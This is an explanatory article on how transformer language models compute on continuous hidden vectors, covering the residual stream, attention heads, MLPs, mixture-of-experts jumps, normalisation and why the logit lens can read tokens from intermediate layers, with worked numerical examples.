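# How transformers compute on continuous vectors, and why the unembedding can read tokens from intermediate states

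## What happens between reading tokens and predicting the next one?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. A chatbot writes an answer by running such a model once per token and appending each new token to the text. Between input and output, the model does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of real numbers, rather than on tokens. These vectors have far fewer entries than there are tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they have no separate entry for each token, such as "cat" or "the".

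Researchers want to know what information those vectors contain. One simple method is to take a vector from the middle of the computation and convert it to token probabilities, using the step that the model itself applies only to the last vector. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this method to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and got sensible words from much of the network. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to make its intermediate vectors readable in this way. To see why the result is odd, we can follow a forward pass, which is a single run of the model from the text to the next token.

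### From text to vectors

A tokeniser, a fixed procedure outside the neural network, first cuts the text into tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte pair encoding (BPE), which builds the vocabulary in advance. BPE starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new entry. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The name "GPT", for example, becomes "G" and "PT". In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues chose bytes over characters because the full set of Unicode symbols would have filled over 130,000 entries before the first merge. Merging also produced separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges across kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, with an exception for spaces. Their vocabulary has V = 50,257 tokens.

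BPE is still in use. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 200,000-token vocabulary that the developers built with BPE from about 10 billion tokens of text.

The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with V rows of D numbers each. D is the width of the model, 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. The row doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same 1,600 numbers whether the text is about rivers or money. GPT-2 adds a second vector to this row that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the first hidden state at that position, h_0.

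### A few terms for vectors

A vector of D numbers is also an arrow in D-dimensional space, and most of what follows depends on how such arrows lie relative to one another.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. The dot product of two vectors also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of given lengths, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle is greater than 90 degrees.

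A vector's D entries are its coordinates along D directions, which together are called a basis. Rotating the basis changes the entries but preserves every length, angle and dot product. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a transformer's hidden states have no privileged basis. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate all the hidden states, together with every matrix that acts on them or adds to them, and the model would behave exactly as before. The design therefore gives no reason to expect a single entry of a hidden state, such as the 700th, to mean anything by itself.

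### The running sum

After the lookup, the vectors pass through L blocks (48 in the largest GPT-2). Each block first applies attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions. It then applies a small feed-forward network, the MLP, to each position separately. In GPT-2, both parts first rescale their input to a standard size. Each block outputs one vector of D numbers per position, which the model adds to the vector already there.

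Write h_l for the hidden state after l blocks. Counting the blocks from 0, write F_l for everything that block l adds. Then

```
h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)        for l = 0, 1, ..., L-1
```

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same notation. F_l includes attention, so its value depends on the hidden states at earlier positions as well as on h_l, although the notation shows only h_l. It never depends on later positions, which is why the model can predict a token without having seen it.

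Applying the formula again and again, from the first block to the last, gives

```
h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + ... + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})
```

The last hidden state is therefore the embedding plus everything that the blocks added, and each earlier hidden state is a partial sum of the same terms. The equation is exact, but changing an early term generally changes the later ones too. The term F_20(h_20), for example, depends on everything that blocks 0 to 19 added.

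Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one block adds stays available to every later block unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

*Week 1*, a page from a Northeastern University course on the inner workings of language models, describes the forward pass as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. The largest GPT-2 has 49 hidden states at each position, h_0 to h_48, and accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so a full grid contains 50,176 vectors. Information moves along a column through addition and across columns through attention.

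Some recent models depart from the plain sum, so the formula above needs changes to describe them. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model diagrams, shows that Tencent's Hy4 keeps four residual streams side by side. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, and a gate on each pass controls how much of the update enters the stream. The experiments on GPT-2 and its close relatives concern models that use the plain sum.

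### From the last vector to a token

Two operations turn h_L into scores. The final norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding W_U, a matrix with one row of D numbers for each of the V tokens, multiplies the result:

```
logits = W_U norm(h_L)
```

A logit is the raw score of one token. In this product the logit of "trumpet" is the dot product between the row for "trumpet" and the normalised hidden state, and GPT-2 computes 50,257 such dot products at once. (Belrose and colleagues write their vectors as rows, as do Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, so in their equations W_U stands on the right. The arithmetic is the same.)

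Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A rule separate from the model then draws one token from the distribution. For Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, Qwen recommends keeping only the 20 most likely tokens, then only the most likely of these needed to reach a combined probability of 0.95. The drawn token is added to the text, and the model looks up its row of the embedding matrix to begin the next pass.

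The same model gives an idea of how sizes have grown since GPT-2:

| | GPT-2, largest version | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, V | 50,257 | 248,320 |
| Width, D | 1,600 | 5,120 |
| Blocks, L | 48 | 64 |
| Numbers in W_U (V × D) | about 80 million | about 1.27 billion |
| Longest input, in tokens | 1,024 | 262,144 |

The Qwen vocabulary figure includes some padding rows that correspond to no token. 48 of the 64 blocks use Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention, which changes the computation inside F_l but not the notation.

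GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, a plain transformer of 2026 with 64 blocks, also shares its input and output embeddings, according to Raschka, while other current models train two separate matrices. Elhage and colleagues explain why W_U should not be thought of as the inverse of the embedding. In a model with no blocks, the embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so the prediction depends only on the current token. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Its unembedding therefore has to turn the embedding of "Barack" into "Obama", whereas a true inverse would return "Barack".

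Without blocks, a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding cannot learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" more often than "Barack" follows "Obama". If we ignore position and normalisation, both scores are the dot product of the two tokens' rows, so they are equal. GPT-2 shares this matrix, so its blocks have to supply all knowledge of which token comes first.

Later comparisons between the model's final prediction and a prediction from some earlier hidden state need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual one is KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the vocabulary,

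```
KL(p || q) = sum over tokens v of  p_v log2(p_v / q_v)
```

The logarithm here is base 2, so KL divergence is measured in bits. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The order of p and q matters. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 each and q gives them 1/4 and 3/4, then KL(p || q) is about 0.21 bits and KL(q || p) is about 0.19 bits. This is one reason KL divergence is not a distance. nostalgebraist first described GPT-2's prediction as jumping away from the input and then moving smoothly towards the output. After a reader's comment, nostalgebraist added a warning that this description was misleading, because a plot of KL divergence against depth does not measure progress along a path.

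### Why a readable middle is surprising

At every position, training compares the probabilities computed from h_L with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. In the largest GPT-2, training therefore applies the unembedding to h_48 at every step, and never to h_1 through h_47. Training also adjusts the shared matrix in its other role, as the table that supplies h_0, but neither role involves applying it to a hidden state in between. The training objective does not reward intermediate states for making sense under W_U.

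At a given position, the stream starts with h_0, which encodes the token there, and ends with h_L, which is used to score candidates for the next token. The middle states lie somewhere between the two, and it is easy to imagine that they resemble neither.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate state by computing W_U norm(h_l) for a middle value of l, and the top tokens are often reasonable. Northeastern illustrates this with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The last position starts from the embedding of "the", and the readouts at increasing depth are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet".

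The running sum makes it possible to say exactly what the procedure leaves out. For any l,

```
h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + ... + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})
```

and reading h_l directly amounts, as Belrose and colleagues put it, to setting all the later updates to zero. Part of a sum need not look like the whole. The omitted terms could be large, or they could carry the entire prediction while the earlier terms hold only intermediate results in some format of their own.

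nostalgebraist gives a sharper version of the worry. Imagine a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector in some arbitrary way. Every layer knows how to deal with the rotation before it, so no information goes missing and the final predictions are the same. But the middle states no longer line up with the rows of W_U, and reading them would produce nonsense. This differs from the harmless rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe, which turns all the hidden states together and W_U along with them. A separate rotation at each depth would destroy the readout while leaving the model's behaviour untouched, so correct predictions at the end cannot by themselves guarantee readable states in the middle. Something about the architecture, or about how training proceeds, has to keep the coordinates roughly aligned.

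Belrose and colleagues found that the same readout failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of transformer language models, so an explanation of why middle states are readable shouldn't imply that they always are. Even where the readout works, the forward pass alone doesn't show whether later blocks use "jazz" at a middle layer to reach "trumpet", or whether "jazz" is only what W_U happens to return for that vector.

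## How do addition, attention and the MLP change a vector?

Block l makes its update F_l in two steps. Attention adds its output first, and the MLP then takes the updated state as its input and adds a second vector. With m_l for the state between the two,

```
m_l     = h_l + Attn(norm(h_l))
h_{l+1} = m_l + MLP(norm(m_l))
```

and F_l(h_l) is the sum of the two added vectors. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, write GPT-2's block as a single equation of this form. Attention and the MLP each have their own norm, with its own learned parameters.

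### One attention head

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses states from a single depth, so in this subsection the subscript gives the position instead of the layer. h_s is the state at position s, and t is the position that the model is updating. Each head has three matrices that each turn a vector of D numbers into a shorter vector of d numbers. Elhage and colleagues give 64 and 128 as common values of d.

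```
query   q_t = W_Q norm(h_t)
key     k_s = W_K norm(h_s)      for every s up to t
value   v_s = W_V norm(h_s)      for every s up to t
```

The dot product of the query at t and the key at s is a score for how strongly position t should draw on position s. The head divides this score by the square root of d, because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

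```
a_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / sqrt(d)) / (sum over r <= t of exp(q_t · k_r / sqrt(d)))
```

Attention turns scaled scores into weights with the same softmax function used at the end of the model, applied to positions instead of tokens. If two positions have scaled scores of 1.10 and 0, their weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, because e^1.10 is about 3 and e^0 is 1.

A fourth matrix, W_O, turns short vectors back into vectors of D numbers. The head's output at position t is

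```
sum over s <= t of  a_ts W_O W_V norm(h_s)
```

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the head takes a weighted average of the value outputs, the vectors W_O W_V norm(h_s), and the model adds only this average to the stream. The average is never longer than the longest value output. Suppose D is 3 and the value outputs are (4, 0, 0) for the first position and (0, 4, 0) for the second. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is (3, 1, 0), a quarter of the way from the first vector to the second. If the state at position t was (0, 0, 2), adding the average gives (3, 1, 2).

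The vector (3, 1, 2) doesn't have to equal any token's embedding. A vocabulary of a thousand tokens has at most a thousand embeddings, so almost no point in this three-dimensional space is a token's embedding. The next operation uses the sum as it is, without rounding it to the nearest embedding.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head has two independent parts. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the information comes from, and W_V and W_O determine what information moves and where in the vector it ends up. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is a linear function of the normalised states. But the attention weights depend on those states, so the head as a whole is not linear.

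W_O W_V is a D × D matrix, but W_V first reduces the vector to d numbers. With D = 1,600 and d = 64, a head can carry at most 64 numbers from any one position. These numbers are not in the coordinates of the stream, so Katz and Belinkov had to multiply them by W_O before converting them into sensible tokens.

Textbooks usually describe attention with several heads as stacking the heads' short vectors into one long vector, then multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as adding separate head outputs, because the large matrix can be cut into one slice per head. In GPT-2 the stacked vector has D entries, 64 from each head, so the largest version has 25 heads in each block. Each head outputs an average of its value outputs, but the model adds the 25 averages, and their sum can be longer than any single value output.

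In some current models, the attention weights sum to less than one. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, that add a learned term to the denominator of each head's softmax. This term, called an attention sink, belongs to no position. If the two exponentials in the example are 3 and 1 and the sink contributes 4, the weights fall from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.125, and the head adds (1.5, 0.5, 0). With a large enough sink, the head adds almost nothing, which an ordinary average can do only if the value outputs are small or cancel.

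### The MLP

The MLP uses one position at a time, so whatever it knows about the rest of the text must already be in that position's vector. Its formula is

```
MLP(norm(m)) = W_out phi(W_in norm(m))
```

W_in has N rows of D numbers and W_out has N columns of D numbers. N is typically four times D, or 6,400 in the largest GPT-2. The function phi acts on each of the N intermediate numbers separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its graph looks like ReLU's with a rounded corner. Without phi, the MLP would be a single linear map, given by the D × D matrix W_out W_in.

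Each of the N numbers after phi is the activation of one neuron. Let r_u be row u of W_in and c_u column u of W_out. Then the same formula reads

```
MLP(norm(m)) = sum over u of  n_u c_u        with  n_u = phi(r_u · norm(m))
```

The row r_u tests for a pattern in the state, and the activation n_u sets how much of the column c_u is added to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues relate this to the work of Geva and colleagues, who compared the MLP to a memory in which the rows are keys and the columns are the stored values. This resembles attention, but the activations need not sum to one, so the MLP's output isn't generally an average of the values.

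Continuing the example, the state is (3, 1, 2), the MLP uses ReLU, and we ignore normalisation. A neuron with row (1, −1, 0) and column (0, 1, 0) has activation 3 − 1 = 2, so it adds (0, 2, 0). A second neuron with row (0, 1, −1) gets 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so it adds nothing. The state is now (3, 3, 2).

Neurons, unlike hidden states, have a privileged basis, because phi acts on each of the N numbers separately. Rotating these numbers before phi and rotating them back afterwards therefore changes the result. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a reason to think that a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning by itself than a single entry of the hidden state.

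Most current models use a gated MLP with three matrices. Writing x for norm(m),

```
MLP(x) = W_out ( Swish(W_gate x) * (W_up x) )
```

where * multiplies matching entries and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), another smoothed ReLU. This is SwiGLU, one of several variants that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out in T5, a Google model that reads a text with gaps and fills them in. A third matrix means more parameters, so Shazeer narrowed the gated layers from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons to keep the total equal. After 524,288 training steps, the error measure (log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with a version that has GELU in place of Swish. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among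 the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and DeepSeek-V4 uses it too.

A gated MLP still sums the columns of its output matrix, each scaled by a neuron's activation, but the activation is now the Swish of one dot product times another dot product. Because the second factor can be negative, a gated neuron can subtract its column as easily as add it. A ReLU neuron can only add its column, and a GELU neuron can subtract at most about 0.17 times its column.

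### The final state as a sum of component outputs

With these formulas, the running sum can go one level deeper than blocks. Writing A_{l,j} for the output of head j in block l and M_l for the output of that block's MLP, all at the same position,

```
h_L = h_0 + (sum over l and j of A_{l,j}) + (sum over l of M_l)
```

Ferrando and colleagues give the same expansion. (GPT-2 also adds some constant bias vectors, which many later models omit.) For the largest GPT-2, the right-hand side has 1,249 terms: the embedding, 1,200 head outputs and 48 MLP outputs. Each head output can be split further by source position, and each MLP output by neuron, with 307,200 neurons in total.

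A later component can remove an old term from this sum only by adding its negative. Suppose a later MLP contains a neuron with row (0, 0, 1) and column (0, 0, −1). At the state (3, 3, 2), its activation is 2, so it adds (0, 0, −2) and the state becomes (3, 3, 0). Because the neuron uses a ReLU, it adds nothing when the third entry is negative, so it removes only positive values.

Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such components in trained models. Some MLP neurons have columns that point almost opposite to their rows, as in the example. Some attention heads draw mainly on the current position and have a W_O W_V matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so along certain directions they add a negative multiple of what was already there. Elhage and colleagues call this "memory management", but they are cautious because the evidence comes from weights, and the same weights could also delete information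 only in particular cases.

Like Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek-V4 keeps four residual streams at each position, so the plain sum does not describe it. Put the four vectors of D numbers in the rows of a matrix X. Each attention or MLP layer then performs

```
X_{l+1} = B X_l + C F_l(A X_l)
```

where A holds four weights that combine the streams into one input, C holds four weights that distribute the output, and B is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the old streams. (Here l counts attention and MLP layers separately.) DeepSeek-AI calls the design manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The constraint is that all entries of B are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. Each new stream therefore starts as a weighted average of the old ones, and averaging can cancel content without any layer writing a negative: if two streams hold (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), their average is zero. The columns of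 B also sum to one, however, so mixing leaves the total of the four streams unchanged. That total still grows by plain addition, with each layer's output multiplied by the sum of the weights in C.

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the streams mix in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 blocks. In the last 21 blocks, B was close to the identity, so the streams mixed little. Replacing B with the exact identity in those blocks raised perplexity on web text by only 1.9%, while the same replacement in the first 22 blocks raised it by 41%. So within one stream, the simple expansion is a fair approximation in the second half of this model but a poor one in the first.

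### Reading and writing directions

Each component receives only the total of the sum, not the separate terms, and reads it through dot products. A neuron's activation depends on the state only through r_u · norm(m), so r_u is its reading direction. The column it adds, c_u, is its writing direction. An attention head has d reading directions for its values, the rows of W_V, and d writing directions, the columns of W_O. Its queries and keys have their own reading directions.

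A component can therefore directly affect another one many blocks later. If an early neuron adds n c to the stream, a later neuron with row r receives n (r · c) from it, apart from the rescaling by the norm. When r and c are perpendicular, the later neuron receives nothing directly from the earlier one, however active the earlier one is. For example, if the earlier neuron is the one above that added (0, 2, 0), a later row of (0, 1, 0) would receive 2 from it, and a row of (1, 0, 0) would receive 0. Multiplying the input matrix of a later layer by the output matrix of an earlier one gives the strength of every direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these strengths virtual weights.

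The directions that components write in can't all be perpendicular. The largest GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, but its stream has 1,600 dimensions and so holds at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers. Because the directions overlap, a component picks up some of what others wrote for different purposes.

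Elhage and colleagues looked for the directions in this space along which the rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices vary most. In large models, a fairly small fraction of the dimensions accounted for most of the variation in each matrix. This leaves room for information that has little effect on the output of W_U.

Elhage and colleagues mostly analyzed small models without MLPs, but *Talking Heads* provides later evidence of narrow channels between layers in GPT-2. It traces, in two language models, a mechanism that suppresses selected items from the context. Early layers write the relevant features into a low-dimensional subspace, and later layers read them from it. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions.

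### What "continuous" means here

Tokens are discrete, so nothing lies between "cat" and "dog". But after the embedding lookup, every formula above accepts any vector of real numbers, including ones that no text would produce. A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input keeps the change in its output as small as one likes. Addition, matrix multiplication, exponentials and GELU are all continuous. Softmax is too, because its denominator is never zero, and so is normalisation as models implement it, because a small added constant prevents division by zero. A chain of continuous functions is continuous, so the final logits depend continuously on the hidden state at any depth.

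In the example, if the first score rises from 1.10 to 1.11, its weight rises by about 0.002, and the average moves slightly towards (4, 0, 0). If the head instead copied only the value output with the highest score, and the scores were 1.00 and 1.01, raising the first score by 0.02 would switch the head's output from (0, 4, 0) to (4, 0, 0).

These functions also have derivatives. (ReLU has none exactly at zero, and programs simply pick a value there.) Collect the derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry in a matrix J, the Jacobian. Then for a small change e,

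```
f(h + e) is approximately f(h) + J e
```

Training uses such derivatives to work out how to change each parameter. But continuity doesn't limit the size of J, so a small change can grow many times over as it passes through the blocks. The approximation may also hold only for very small e.

### Where small changes cause jumps

Computers store each number with a limited number of bits, so the vectors in a running model lie on a fine grid, not a true continuum. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has steps of 1/128 between 1 and 2, and steps of 2 between 256 and 512. If an entry of the hidden state is 256 and a block adds 0.5 to it in BF16, the result is still 256. An addition can therefore be lost even if no later block cancels it. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of each stored key and value in 8 bits and the weights of its routed experts in 4 bits, which can distinguish at most 16 values. Rounding also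 makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so DeepSeek-AI wrote special routines to make its results match bit for bit between training and use. Rounding errors are usually small compared with the vectors, so the continuous formulas still describe a model like GPT-2 well.

Mixture-of-experts models have much larger jumps. Such a model replaces the MLP with many smaller MLPs, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A router computes a score z_i for each expert i from the incoming vector x, usually by a linear map, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. In the standard form, with S for the selected set and E_i for the function that expert i computes,

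```
output = sum over i in S of  g_i E_i(x)        with  g_i = exp(z_i) / (sum over j in S of exp(z_j))
```

Suppose that k = 2 and that experts 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2, 1 and just under 1. The router selects experts 1 and 2 with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If a tiny change in x raises expert 3's score just above expert 2's, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and gets the same weight of about 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (4, 0, 0) and expert 3 outputs (0, 4, 0), the result jumps a distance of about 1.5, no matter how small the change in x was.

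Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, work out where these jumps occur. The space of inputs divides into regions, one for each possible set of selected experts, and the layer is smooth inside each region. The boundaries, where a selected and an unselected expert tie, have zero volume, so an input almost never falls exactly on one. But an input that random noise keeps moving will eventually cross a boundary, and the first crossing almost surely involves a tie between just two experts. They also measured the jumps in a four-layer image model that ran four of its 32 experts at a time. As they shrank the step across a boundary towards zero, the difference in output did not shrink with it. They had picked an input with a large gap, so the measurement confirms that such jumps occur but is weak evidence of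 their usual size, especially in a large language model.

The risk of switching experts depends on the margin between a token's lowest selected score and its highest unselected one. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the selection cannot change. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the same error in a predicted routing state can therefore be harmless for one token but switch the experts for another near a boundary.

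Switching experts can change the model's predictions. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the text and the parameters fixed and added noise to the routing. As the noise grew, the token that had ranked first fell in rank, and the 20 most likely tokens overlapped less with the original 20. Because the experiment forced the experts to change, it doesn't show how often ordinary small disturbances would change them.

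Some of DeepSeek-V4's attention layers can also cause jumps, because they keep only the k highest-scoring entries, each a compressed summary of several earlier tokens. But in the model's first few blocks, expert selection depends only on the token's identity, so changing the hidden state can't switch the experts.

Some designs remove the jumps. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the top-k rule with ReLU, so an expert's weight is zero at the point where it switches on or off. Tran Huu and colleagues instead blend in experts whose scores fall just short of the cutoff. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, this lowered perplexity from 35.52 to 34.35, although the model ran 2.5 experts on average instead of 2. A version that phased out the blending during training and ended with exactly 2 experts still reached 34.62.

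In models that keep the hard selection, a Jacobian describes small changes only while the selected set stays the same, not the jump that occurs when that set changes. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments on GPT-2, because GPT-2 has no experts and averages over all earlier positions.

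## What does normalisation change, and why does the readout need it?

The norm in the formulas so far has two common versions, LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a vector h of D numbers,

```
LayerNorm(h) = g * (h - mean(h) 1) / sqrt(var(h) + eps) + b
RMSNorm(h)   = g * h / sqrt(mean(h^2) + eps)
```

The 1 after mean(h) is a vector of D ones. As before, * multiplies matching entries. mean(h) and var(h) are the mean and variance of the entries of h, and mean(h^2) is the mean of their squares. The gain g and the bias b are vectors of D learned numbers, and each norm in a model has its own. RMSNorm usually has no bias. The tiny constant eps only prevents division by zero, so we ignore it from here on. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, but most later models use RMSNorm.

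### Only the direction survives

For the state (3, 1, 2), LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 2, from each entry, which leaves (1, −1, 0). This removes (2, 2, 2), the state's component along the all-ones vector. The remainder is perpendicular to that component because its entries sum to zero. LayerNorm then divides by the standard deviation of the entries, about 0.82, which gives (1.22, −1.22, 0). RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides (3, 1, 2) by the root mean square of its entries, about 2.16, which gives (1.39, 0.46, 0.93).

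Both results have length 1.73, the square root of 3. The length of any vector is sqrt(D) times the root mean square of its D entries, so dividing by the root mean square always leaves a vector of length sqrt(D), which is 40 in the largest GPT-2.

The state (30, 10, 20) would give the same two results as (3, 1, 2). Before the gain, RMSNorm preserves only the direction of a vector. LayerNorm preserves only the direction of the vector after its mean is subtracted, so it also gives the same result for (3, 1, 2) and (13, 11, 12). The gain then rescales each entry, but it uses the same factors for every input, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

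We can also get rid of the gain as a separate step. The next operation after a norm is always a matrix multiplication, and for the final norm

```
W_U (g * x) = (W_U diag(g)) x
```

where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying column i of W_U by g_i once, in advance, has the same effect as applying the gain to every input. (In GPT-2 one has to do this to a copy, since the embedding uses the same matrix.) The same trick works for the matrices inside the blocks.

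The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues left aside the effect of normalisation. Rotating the input to RMSNorm without its gain rotates the output in the same way, so one can still rotate all the hidden states of an RMSNorm model without changing its behaviour. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the component along the all-ones vector, so only rotations that leave this vector in place preserve the model's behaviour.

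### Long states turn less

GPT-2 and most current models are pre-norm, which means that each block normalises its input but the model adds the block's output to the unnormalised state. If we doubled the hidden state at one position, the next block would add the same update as before. But that update would change the state's direction less, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. When an update is perpendicular to the state, the tangent of the angle it turns the state through is the update's length divided by the state's. Such an update of length 1 turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees and a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees.

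Adding updates to a state tends to make it longer. If h_0 has length 1 and every block adds an update of length 1 perpendicular to the current state, h_l has length sqrt(1 + l) by Pythagoras' theorem. After 48 blocks the length is 7. The first update turns the state by 45 degrees and the 48th by about 8. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same square-root growth, on average, for independent random updates. Updates that point partly along the state lengthen it faster, and only updates that point sufficiently against it shorten it.

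A block can weaken an old term in the stream without subtracting it, by adding something larger before the next normalisation. For example, RMSNorm turns the state (2, 0, 0) into (1.73, 0, 0). If a block adds (0, 6, 0), the state becomes (2, 6, 0), which normalises to (0.55, 1.64, 0). The first entry of the stream is still 2, but later blocks receive less than a third of its earlier normalised value.

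Measurements confirm the growth in trained models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analyses. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in a Llama model over five sampled layers, all before the final ones. The ranges of layers differ, so these factors can't be used to rank the models. Absolute lengths varied even more. At each sampled layer, the states of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as Llama's.

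Later updates may not keep pace with this growth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) divided the length of each update by the length of the state it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Later blocks could learn larger weights to compensate, but most training uses weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the Qwen 3 models the ratio fell less, and the 32B version used all its layers, so pre-norm alone doesn't force the drop. A layer with a small ratio can still be useful, since skipping a single late layer in Llama changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

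A model can get around weight decay by increasing the gains of its norms. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that growing gains in the blocks' input norms probably produce the larger late updates. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that the gains in 16 language models tend to grow with depth, most clearly in the norm before the MLP. The gain vectors also change direction from layer to layer. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the two trends together as a code for the layer's depth. The need for larger updates would explain the growth without such a code, but not the change in direction. Either way, a readout from the middle of the model uses the gain of the final norm, which training fitted to h_L alone.

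Researchers disagree about whether the growth in the state's length is a defect. Figliolia and Millidge scale each update in proportion to the current length, so that a late block can change the state's direction as easily as an early one. In mixture-of-experts models with 18 to 40 layers, their design reached a lower loss than the ordinary one at every depth, with the largest gain in the deepest model. Srivastava and Kanan let the state grow even more than usual, but scale down each block's input and scale up its output. Their design also reached a lower loss than ordinary pre-norm, at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Both designs help late blocks make updates large enough to matter, but one limits the state's length and the other increases it, so length alone is probably not the problem.

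*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the length of the state as "close to free in the forward direction and consequential in the backward one". The derivative of RMSNorm shows why. With the gain left out, and u for the vector of length 1 that points along h,

```
J = (sqrt(D) / |h|) (I - u u^T)
```

where |h| is the length of h and I is the identity matrix. The second factor removes any change along h, which norm ignores. The first divides every other change by the length of the state. Making a state ten times as long therefore leaves the output of the norm as it was, but makes that output ten times less sensitive to a small change in the state. Training relies on these derivatives, so it is affected by the length even though the next block's output is not.

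### Length as temperature

The final norm does for W_U what the other norms do for the blocks. Write s(h) for the number that the norm divides by, and W' for the unembedding with the gain merged into it. (With LayerNorm we can merge the subtraction too, by subtracting from each row of W' its own mean.) Then

```
logits = W' h / s(h) + W_U b
```

The first term depends only on the direction of h, and the second is the same for every input. We assume for now that b is zero.

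If we skip the division by s(h), doubling the state doubles every logit. The tokens stay in the same order, but softmax gives them different probabilities. In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying those logits by 10 raises the first token's probability above 0.9999, while multiplying them by 0.1 gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

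Temperature has this effect in text generation: it divides all logits before softmax, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. Without normalisation, the length of the state acts as an inverse temperature.

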